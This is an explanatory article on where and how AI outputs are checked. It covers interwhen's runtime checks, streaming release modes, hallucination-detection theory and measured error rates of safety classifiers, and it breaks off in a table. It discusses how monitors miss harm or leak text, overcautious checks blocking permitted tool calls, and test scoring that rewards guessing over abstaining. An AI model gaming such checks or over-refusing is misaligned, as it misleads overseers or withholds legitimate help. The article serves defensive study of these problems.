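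If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of an error, about 33% of runs contain at least one. A single check at the end that catches 80% of faulty runs lets through 0.33 × 0.2, or about 6.6% of all runs. If an equally good check runs at every step and the system repairs whatever it finds, the chance of an uncaught error at each step is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. Over 20 steps, 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 7.7% of runs, contain an uncaught error. This is slightly worse because the step checks must catch every error in a run, while the final check only has to flag the run once.

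This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, and that the checks' misses are too. It also assumes that every repair works, that the system fixes or withholds every run it catches at the end, and that judging a whole run is no harder than judging a single step.

Errors in real runs are connected. Wang and colleagues discard everything after the first mistaken step, because the later steps rest on a false premise even if they look valid. The 33% still holds if 2% is the chance of a *first* error at each step. But connected errors make early checks more useful, because catching the first error prevents the ones it would have caused.

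Checking only the final message interrupts fewer flawless runs than checking every step. If a check wrongly flags 5% of good steps, it will interrupt 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of flawless 20-step runs at least once. A single check of the final message with the same false alarm rate would interrupt 5% of them.

If one of the 20 steps is a refund and the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a check on the last message leaves that error rate at 2%, however good the check is, because the money has already been sent. A check before the refund that catches 80% of mistakes lowers the rate to 0.4%. Even for errors that the system could still repair, the final check can't catch 80% unless it receives the evidence, such as the version of the policy that the agent used. The case for step checks therefore depends on side effects and the evidence available to each check, and much less on the number of steps.

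### Checking the reasoning as the model writes it

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts checking before there is any answer. A powerful language model first turns a written policy into small programs, usually one for each rule, which a person can review. For example, one rule for a simulated shop requires the credit for a cancelled order to go back to the original payment method. Before the cancellation runs, the program for this rule compares where the credit is going with how the order was paid for.

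While the assistant works, interwhen regularly extracts the facts that these programs need, directly from tool calls where it can. Otherwise it copies the model's work so far and has the model fill in the facts in the copy, so that the original can continue. If a program finds a violation, interwhen discards what the model has written since the copy and gives the model a description of the error. After five failed corrections, it returns "No solution". The programs run in the background, so a run without violations loses almost no time. Only a tool call that would change something has to wait for its check.

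Bhat and colleagues tried this on 114 simulated telephone-company support tasks, in the version where the agent has all the customer's information from the start. Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, succeeded on 32.2% of them by itself and on 87.7% with the full system, while writing slightly less text. The written policy alone raised success to 42.1%. Adding rules based on some of the agent's runs raised it to 71.1%. For example, the written policy allowed a top-up of at most 2 GB of data, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. A final check that the agent had made all the tool calls the request needed raised success to 87.7%. A company that has only its rulebook should probably expect a gain closer to that from the written policy alone. On the shop tasks, the policy and the added rules together raised success from 34.2% to 44.7%.

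Another of their experiments separates the effect of checking early from the effect of having good checks. They ran the same checking programs either during the reasoning or only on the final answer, with up to four attempts each. Checking during the reasoning gave 97.9% correct answers on maze questions, compared with 88.8% for checking only the final answer, and 76.5% compared with 64.0% on a programming test. Both methods scored 99.5% on a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24.

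The puzzle's answer is a sum that anyone can verify, so it can be checked from the final answer alone. The maze questions are multiple choice, so a check has only a single letter to examine. Allowing four attempts instead of two did not change the answer-only score on the mazes, and the model wrote no extra text, which suggests that the check rarely sent an answer back. This fits the conclusion from the 20-step example that a final check is limited by the evidence available to it.

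Bhat and colleagues also describe the process mathematically. At each step, a compliant run breaks a rule with probability δ, and the checks catch an existing violation with probability β. If the model never recovers unaided, every repair works and there are no false alarms, the share of long runs in violation at any moment settles at δ/(δ + β). With the earlier figures of 2% and 80%, that is about 2.4%, well below 7.7%. The share is lower because the calculation assumes that later checks can catch violations that earlier ones missed. A later check can help with a mistaken belief about the returns policy but not with a refund that has already gone out, and a program that misses a mistake once may miss it every time. For the two telephone-company rules that the team could measure, the model without checks had a 45% chance of breaking a rule at each step and never recovered. With the checks,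 compliance rose from 62% to 100%.

The system has drawbacks. On a set of general safety tasks, some rules were vague, such as a warning against calling tools before the agent has the necessary information. The programs were too cautious and blocked tool calls that the agent needed for tasks it could have completed safely. Bhat and colleagues also can't guarantee that the programs cover every rule, especially those that a policy leaves unstated.

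### Blocking, buffered and streaming release

As with the refund, the system can check the final response before or after the step that can't be undone. With blocking release, the system runs every check on the whole answer before showing it. With buffered release, it checks each chunk of text before showing it. With streaming release, it shows the text immediately while the checks run in the background.

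Users notice the delay when a response is held back for checking. In NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, the first words appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without, over 20 requests. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes blocking release as the default and warns that with streaming, content that breaks the rules "may briefly appear". When a developer turns streaming on, AWS and Microsoft both default to buffered release and offer immediate display as an option. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* notes that the immediate mode can't mask private information. The user would see a phone number, for example, before the filter found it.

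According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the signal to stop arrives within about 1,000 characters, or roughly 150 to 200 words, of the offending text. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the application receives the opening words before a signal identifies protected material and ends the stream. Microsoft tells developers to have their applications remove text already on the screen, but the user may have read or copied it by then. Microsoft's *Content filtering* records that only approved customers could use this streaming mode when it was new, but it is now open to all.

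The kettle reply, "We refunded $40 to your card today. It should arrive within five working days," is 78 characters long. With streaming release and a 1,000-character limit, the customer could read all of it before any warning was due.

Buffered release reduces this exposure but doesn't end it. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* sets the default interval between checks on an agent's streamed reply at 50 characters, so the first chunk of the kettle reply would end at about "It should arrive". The customer would read that the refund had been paid while the arrival time was still unchecked. Classifiers that score partial text must also judge each piece without the text that follows. AWS doesn't stream an agent's final response unless the developer turns streaming on.

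A partial answer can also mislead when the whole answer would not. Suppose the reply is "You can return the kettle for a full refund, unless you bought it more than 30 days ago," and a filter stops it at the comma. The displayed text passed the filter's check, but a customer who bought the kettle two months ago would now expect a refund. Microsoft recommends its buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and its immediate mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing.

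## What theory says about checking an answer automatically

The placement of a check determines what it can examine and whether it runs in time. Several groups of theorists have recently used proofs to study whether any program could reach the right verdict, even when well placed. Their theorems are certain only for the simplified detectors and models they define, and a real release check usually meets some of the assumptions but not others.

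### Learning from correct examples alone

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations from examples. They assume a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector doesn't know which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement turns up eventually. It can also look up whether a statement is true in a given possible world and whether the model would produce it. After each example, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds "in the limit" if its guesses are all correct from some point on, however late.

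Suppose a shop has an endless series of numbered orders and has refunded either all of them or all but one. A detector must check the model's claim that every order was refunded, using only a stream of confirmed refunds. If order 123 hasn't appeared, its confirmation may still be coming, or the order may not have been refunded. If the detector approves the claim, it does so after finitely many confirmations, and it could have received the same ones if one of the remaining orders had not been refunded. It could withdraw its approval while order 123 is missing, but that confirmation could then arrive while order 124 is still missing. This could repeat forever, so no detector is guaranteed to settle on the right answer.

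Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when the examples are enough to identify the real world. Dana Angluin's 1980 condition for identification is that each possible world has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its true statements that doesn't also fit a world with only some of the same truths. The world with every order refunded has no tell-tale, because any finite set of refunds also fits a world with one refund fewer. If the shop knew that exactly one order had no refund, the detector could keep guessing the lowest-numbered order without a confirmation, and it would eventually be right.

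Detection becomes possible for every such list of worlds if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector simply approves the model until it receives a labelled falsehood that the model would produce. In the shop, the stream would sooner or later include "order 123: no refund". But the theorem assumes that every false statement eventually arrives with a correct label, so the method relies almost entirely on the labels. Karbasi and colleagues see the result as support for training models on human feedback. The theorem does show that labelled errors carry information that correct examples lack, but how many a detector needs remains an open question.

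Both theorems concern everything a model would ever say, whereas a release check judges one response. For one response, correct examples are enough in the limit. The check flags the response until every claim in it has appeared among the confirmed truths, so it eventually clears a response whose claims are all true and never clears one that contains a false claim. A strict groundedness check works in much the same way and has the same drawback of raising a false alarm on every true claim that nothing has confirmed yet. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out release checks, but a customer can't wait indefinitely for the confirming examples to appear.

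Real examples also contain mistakes. In the case where exactly one order has no refund, a single false confirmation can defeat any detector, because a stream that lists every order fits all the possible worlds equally well. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of feedback, in which each observation is a pair of statements, one true and one false, without showing which is which. Every correct pair in this example must include the order without a refund, so a learner can find that order despite any finite number of wrong pairs. If the wrong pairs never stop, however rare they become, no learner can be sure of telling any two worlds apart. That is a worst case in which an adversary places the errors, and random mistakes may do less damage.

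### When producing is easier than checking

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that, in the setting Karbasi and colleagues use, a program can always learn to produce new true statements as long as every possible world has infinitely many of them. In the shop, the program could skip the lowest-numbered order without a confirmation and state that the next unconfirmed order has a refund. If one order has no refund, all the orders before it eventually get their confirmations, and from then on the program always skips that order. The program never determines whether any refund is missing.

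The producer has an easier task than the detector because it chooses what to claim, while the detector must judge whatever the model claims. Real assistants have less of this freedom, since a true statement about order 124 doesn't help a customer who asks about order 123.

### The inequality between producing and classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach the opposite conclusion for a model that has learned to imitate its training text. They divide the plausible responses into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and set the model a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half the test items are valid responses from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model counts as calling a response valid if it gives that response a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

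err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here err is the chance that the model produces an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items that it misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Training a model to predict the next word tends to keep δ small.

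The factor of two comes from comparing the test with the model's output. An error that the model wrongly calls valid makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. Valid responses that the model wrongly rejects also lead to errors. If the model is calibrated, it gives the responses below the threshold about as much probability as they have in the training text. It gives the valid ones among them a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest goes to errors.

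Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error and misclassifies half the test. Since δ is zero, the inequality gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, on how often the model generates a wrong date. Its true error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

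This example also shows that classifying answers can be "easier" than producing them even when the model can't tell right from wrong. The model scores 50% as a classifier by chance, because half the items are errors, but it guesses the right answer only 0.3% of the time. A release check has a harder task, because the errors a model actually makes are often more convincing than random ones, so nobody can convert the inequality into a miss rate for a real check.

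Kalai and colleagues then apply the result to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the training data grows, so the guaranteed minimum error rate for a calibrated model would be about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. The theorem gives no useful bound for facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong.

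Some of this work uses "true" in a restricted sense. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework Kalai and colleagues build on, a fact is whatever the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one, so the result is about groundedness. The newer inequality allows any division of responses into valid ones and errors, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors.

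Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions these cover, reply "I don't know" to the rest, and never be wrong. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, so the inequality would still hold.

### Marks for guessing

Later training should teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores, on average, a tenth of a point more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine of them marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

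One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and no answer scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple check in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the question stated the marking scheme, the check improved the scores of all four models. Without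 it, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better never answering.

A release check can create the same incentive to guess as a test. If it rejects "I don't know" as incomplete but can't recognise a plausible wrong answer, a system that regenerates rejected drafts will replace honest abstentions with guesses. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because whenever the search finds nothing, a guess is still more likely to pass the check than "I don't know".

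*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But a model will abstain only where its confidence is low. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers random facts that make up a tiny fraction of all plausible statements. A model with too little memory to store these facts will tend to accept many false statements as true, and it can do so with high confidence.

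### Filters with limited computing power

Karbasi and colleagues give their detector unlimited time, but a release check may have only a second or two. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters with limited computing power that screen an untrusted model without access to its internals. All their results assume that certain calculations are as slow as cryptographers believe.

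Their main result concerns filters on the user's message. For some models, there are harmful requests that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. Ball and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that the filter is much faster. A filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and then someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

The result on output filters applies even to filters that run longer than the model, but it assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter has access to when the model writes the response. Under that assumption, for every model there is another that gives harmful responses no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. The plan might read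 well, and the harm might become clear only after the company followed it.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their proofs show only that this is true of some possible models, not that ordinary training produces them. They accept that the models in their main result may behave in contrived ways, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before somebody exploited them. They also acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A customer's card number in the kettle reply is an example of such harm. The theorem is more worrying for advice whose consequences are hard to foresee, especially if there is reason to distrust the model.

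### Proofs and quotations, forecasts and diagnoses

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone with a reliable checker can produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the advantage of checking is that it avoids the search. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Whether a clever method can always avoid such searches is an open question, known as P versus NP. Some calculations involve no search. Checking the total of a column of figures, for example, more or less requires adding them up again, although this takes software little computing power.

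A proof in a formal language is the ideal case, since a program can check every line. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), an exact test needs rules that somebody has settled in advance. Games, formal mathematics and software that comes with its own tests have such rules. A quotation is also easy to check if the source is available, because software can search for the exact words, but deciding whether the quotation is fair to its context takes judgement.

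Ordinary factual claims are harder to check than they look. *SoK* (2026) gives the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025", whose truth depends on which population, period, measure and revision of the data it refers to. A fall from 5% to 4.5% would make it true if 10% means a relative change, but false if it means percentage points. The evidence may also neither support nor refute a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore has its judge model choose between "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", because a judge without the third option tends to treat a claim as false when the evidence doesn't mention it.

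A model may recognise a fact that it can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a correct answer and reject a wrong one before they could give the answer themselves, and they kept this ability better than recall when they were later trained on other material. After a fact was updated, they gave the new answer but confirmed both the old and new answers. A judge model that had learned one refund time and then been updated with another might therefore approve either "five working days" or "ten working days".

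The right outside evidence can settle such a case. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), the same model judged 87.3% of 63 claims correctly with the right evidence, 81.0% with none, and only 38.1% with the results of a simple search.

With a forecast, the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet. If an assistant tells a user that money "should arrive within five working days", a release check can compare this with the payment company's published times but not with when the money arrives. Checking whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance tests the forecaster over many forecasts, but a particular forecast may still be wrong. A diagnosis is about something that is already the case, but several illnesses can fit the same symptoms, so a checker who sees only the conversation may need new evidence, such as a blood test, more than better reasoning.

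Completeness has the same asymmetry as the stream of refunds. One omission shows that an answer is incomplete, but failing to find one proves little unless the checker knows everything the answer should include. For the kettle customer's two questions, the checker can list the required items from the message. If the customer asks for every reason a kettle might stop working, the checker has to work out the list itself, which is the task the model was given.

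## Tests of safety classifiers on finished and streaming responses

The theorems about filters don't give error rates for the safety classifiers that companies use. Researchers have to measure those rates by running a classifier on labelled responses or real traffic and counting what it flags. Seven papers from 2026 report such tests. In five of them, the developers tested their own classifier and usually helped choose the test data, the policy and the rival classifiers, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

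### What the classifier reads

The simplest safety classifier reads only the response and gives it a score, usually between 0 and 1. This can catch a slur or a card number, but many responses are harmful only as answers to a particular question. "Yes, you can leave it on overnight" is safe advice about a night light but could kill somebody who asked about a charcoal barbecue indoors. Most recent classifiers therefore also read the user's prompt.

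If the response is still being written, the classifier has to produce a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, write the score at token *t* as

*p*ₜ = P(unsafe | *x*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ),

where *x* is the prompt and *r*₁ … *r*ₜ is the response so far. The system also needs a rule for when to stop. HaloGuard stops the response if one score reaches 0.975 or if two in a row reach 0.70. The first condition can catch a harmful answer only a few words long, and the second catches an answer that drifts into harm gradually. Once the rule has fired, nothing later in the response can reverse it.

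The beginning of an answer is often ambiguous. "To get into the account, you first need" could introduce instructions for resetting a password or for breaking into somebody else's email. Stopping the response there will interrupt good answers, but waiting may let harmful text through. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict from each partial response whether the whole response would be harmful. Lenin and colleagues instead labelled each token as safe up to the point where the harm begins, so that the classifier would learn both whether and when to stop a response.

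### Anthropic's two-stage system

Sharma and colleagues described the first version of a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" in its name is a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content that a language model uses to write training examples. It is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. In the first version, one classifier read the user's message and another read only the response. The system raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

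In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (January 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the response together with the conversation. This worked better but used 50% more compute than the old pair. They then reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight check reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't block the user's answer, so the first stage can tolerate many of them.

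The cheap check is a probe on the model's activations, the numbers that Claude computes internally as it processes each token. Claude needs these numbers anyway to choose its next token, so the probe gets them for nothing. It multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*p*ₜ = σ(*w*ᵀψₜ + *b*).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from every layer of the model at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The sum in brackets is called a logit. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability, so a positive logit means that the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%.

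A single odd token can get a very high logit. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over a sliding window of *M* = 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/*M*) Σₖ (*w*ᵀψₜ₋ₖ + *b*), with *k* running from 0 to *M* − 1.

If one token in the window has a logit of 8 and the other fifteen have −2 each, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% chance of harm. Without averaging, that one token would almost certainly have set off the alarm. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that it has to store only one number between tokens.

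Ambiguous openings also cause problems in training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so the same innocent opening may be labelled harmful in one example and harmless in another. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues give most of the weight to the tokens that the probe already scores highest. The probe then receives almost no penalty for rating an innocent opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. This suits streaming, where a single alarm ends the answer.

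When the probe's score passes its threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model trained for this job, reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two logits:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier).

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined logit is −0.7, or a 33% chance of harm. Averaging helps because the two make different mistakes. In tests on recorded conversations, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with those of a separate classifier.

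The probe needs very little compute. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The whole system needs roughly 40 times less compute than the single classifier that reads every exchange in full, and about 29 times less than the old pair. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account for general readers, puts the extra compute at about 1% of what running the model requires.

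Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, which, like AWS's detect mode, blocks nothing. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were flagged.

The improvement was probably smaller than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests, because the older figure came from different traffic and from a system with a different list of restricted content. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of real queries. The new system flags about a third less than that, but slightly more than two intermediate designs, which flagged 0.038% and 0.036%.

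Anthropic calls the 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused, including harmful ones. Hardly any traffic concerns weapons of this kind, so the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%. We can't tell from this figure how many of the flags were right or how many harmful queries the system missed, because nobody had labelled a month of conversations. The closest thing to evidence on misses comes from people Anthropic invited to try to get past the system. In about 1,700 hours, they found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight test questions.

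### Prompts are easier to judge than responses

Labelled test sets show how often classifiers miss unsafe text. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 classifiers built by others on prompts, reasoning and final responses. They gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe, to two ordinary models and two copies altered to rarely refuse. This produced 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and response. Three larger models labelled each part by majority vote, and people reviewed the label when no model in the majority could support it with a real quotation from the text.

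The team scored the classifiers by F1, a kind of average of the share of flags that are right and the share of harmful items the classifier catches. The mean F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final responses and 66.3% on reasoning. Fourteen of the 18 classifiers followed that order. The results confirm a suspicion, based on OpenAI's separate channels, that a classifier tuned to finished answers does worse on reasoning.

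Individual classifiers varied widely around these means. On final responses, F1 ranged from 34.7% for the first Llama Guard to 86.1% for YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which missed 10.6% of harmful responses and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. Even the best classifiers were poor at identifying the words that made a response unsafe. The passages YuFeng-XGuard picked out in final responses overlapped with the labelled evidence by only 13.7%, where 100% is a perfect match. Such passages would be of little use for redacting the harmful part of a response and releasing the rest.

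Lenin and colleagues, who work for the company that makes HaloGuard, also found higher scores for prompts than for responses on three public test sets that label both. The gap was small on two of them (98.7% for prompts against 96.4% for responses, and 87.9% against 83.5%) but very large on the third (95.9% against 71.9%). They used different classifiers for prompts and responses, so the comparison is only approximate.

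An early version of HaloGuard judged the prompt instead of the response. It was tested on 332 pairs of responses written for the purpose. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. HaloGuard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one, a mistake that a classifier reading the responses would surely make in a few pairs. On the harmful responses, it typically fired 40 tokens before any harm began.

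This happened because nearly 98% of the harmful responses in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well without reading any further. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy on 106,043 new responses built around matched pairs, then averaged it with the original. F1 on six public test sets rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false alarms fell by 38%. An earlier attempt that took less work, relabelling some 19,000 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful counterparts, halved the false alarms but lowered the share of harmful responses caught by 17 percentage points. The released version still flags 14.3% of safe responses and misses 19.5% of harmful ones.

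Judging the prompt also blocks good replies to bad requests. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) built the classifier OutGuard to avoid this in models that take both images and text. Like Anthropic's probe, it reads activations. Its training labels describe the response, so refusals and warnings count as safe. With one open model, LLaVA 1.6, OutGuard blocked 7.5% of acceptable responses and missed 5.5% of harmful ones.

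An older method blocked 62.5% of acceptable responses in the same test. When Li and Zhan retrained it with their own labels, it blocked only 11.2%, but its miss rate rose from 0.3% to 9.5%. Most of the drop in false alarms therefore came from changing what the label describes, and the new design improved both rates by a smaller amount. OutGuard still over-refuses when harmless questions contain alarming words, such as how to kill the lights in a theatre. It blocked 58% of responses to such questions with LLaVA and 63% with a second model, while competing methods blocked between 71% and 100%.

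### Whether the classifier should reason first

Some classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared one of these with ResponseGuard, Na's own classifier, which gives its score in a single step. On responses, ResponseGuard had an F1 of 77.3% and the reasoning classifier 76.6%. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict and the reasoning classifier about ten seconds. On prompts, the reasoning classifier scored higher, 78.7% to 75.9%, mostly because of images.

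The two classifiers were built from different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A second experiment is more persuasive. Na had the reasoning classifier redo its reasoning several times for the same text, and only 2.5% of verdicts changed. Longer reasoning was also no more accurate than shorter reasoning. Na's explanation is that the evidence of harm is usually explicit in the response, so little reasoning is needed.

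A classifier must be fast to check a response as it streams. ResponseGuard rereads the answer after each sentence, which would be impractical if each check took ten seconds. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way through, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which is a very high error rate to accept for early stopping. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because many of the harmless answers in such test sets respond to alarming questions.

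Na attributes the early stops to harmful answers getting to the point in their first sentence or two. That may be right, but the shortcut in HaloGuard would produce the same early stops. A test on matched pairs would distinguish the two explanations.

Lenin and colleagues recommend buffered release where even a small leak would be unacceptable. Their averaging made HaloGuard worse at catching harm that begins partway through a response. In an earlier round of the work, the retrained copy alone recognised the onset of harm 72.6% of the time, while the averaged version did so only 47.6% of the time, despite having a better F1.

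### How one score hides two kinds of error

Classifiers with a high F1 can still behave very differently. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and four dedicated safety classifiers, none of them Hu's own, on about 1,400 items from seven public test sets. Half of the items were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Most of the models are small and fairly old, and only one of the seven sets clearly consists of responses paired with prompts. The exact rates therefore matter less than the large differences between models.

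On average, the dedicated classifiers raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but some missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. WildGuard flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%, though its training data overlapped with one of the test sets.

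Which of these a company should prefer depends on how common harm is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu gives a formula for the average cost per item. With base rate *b*, false alarm rate *f*, miss rate *m*, and a miss that costs λ times as much as a false alarm, it is

*R* = (1 − *b*)*f* + *b*λ*m*.

If 1% of responses are harmful, Llama Guard 3 is a better choice than WildGuard as long as a miss is less than about 35 times as bad as a false alarm. A company might well set this ratio, λ, below 35 for mild rudeness, but it would set it far higher for encouragement to suicide.

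Hu also measured calibration, which here means whether a classifier is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. All six general models were overconfident. Dividing each model's logits by one fitted number shrank the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but changed no decisions because the items stayed in the same order. OLMo had the smallest gap of the five models that Hu ranked and the highest miss rate, so good calibration does not show that a classifier works well.

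If a company wants people to review the doubtful cases, the ranking of cases by confidence is what matters. With Gemma-2-9B, sending the least confident half to a reviewer cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4%. With OLMo, the error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because OLMo made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) show in *Iris Content Guard* how this affects a check with a fixed limit on false alarms. Iris, a product of their own company, Reflection, scores a prompt or a response for 14 kinds of harm. It is designed to sort logged conversations for review, but a release check could use the same scores. A panel of three language models labeled the 4,338 test responses, about a quarter of them as harmful.

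Iris had the highest F1 on responses, at 89.0%, followed by GLM-5.3-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model, at 81.3%. At that setting, GLM flagged 11.0% of safe responses. When Ovalle and colleagues raised each model's threshold until it flagged at most 5% of safe responses, Iris caught 93.2% of the harmful ones and GLM caught 48.3%. Shieldstral, a much smaller classifier with an F1 of 71.0%, caught 65.7%, so a company that needed to stay under the 5% limit and chose between GLM and Shieldstral by F1 would have picked the worse one.

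The scores of reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1. Na found the same pattern, with 99.8% of the reasoning classifier's scores at one end or the other. GLM's false alarms are nearly as confident as its correct flags, so a threshold high enough to remove half of the false alarms also removes many correct flags. With false alarms limited to 10%, GLM catches 87.0% of harmful responses. Less reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. At the 5% limit, Qwen3.8-27B caught more harmful responses on a lower reasoning setting (57.2% against 39.5%), while GLM caught fewer.

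Iris had some advantage here because it learned Reflection's policy in training, while most of the systems it was compared with had to apply that policy from written instructions.

Another weakness of F1 is that it changes with the share of responses that are unsafe. YuFeng-XGuard scored an F1 of 86.1% on a test where 45% of responses were unsafe. With the same miss and false alarm rates, its F1 would be about 11% on traffic where 1% of responses are unsafe.

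### A hundred harmful responses in a million

In real traffic, a given kind of harm may appear in far fewer than 1% of responses. Suppose an assistant sends a million responses and 100 of them are harmful. A check with Iris's rates at the 5% limit would catch 93 of the 100, but it would also flag 5% of the safe responses, or about 50,000. Fewer than 0.2% of its flags would be correct. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flag would need more than 800 hours to review them all.

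The other classifiers do no better on the same assumption:

| Classifier | Who tested it | Harmful responses caught, of 100 | Safe responses flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, at the 5% limit | Ovalle and colleagues, its developers | 93 | 50,000 | 0.19% |
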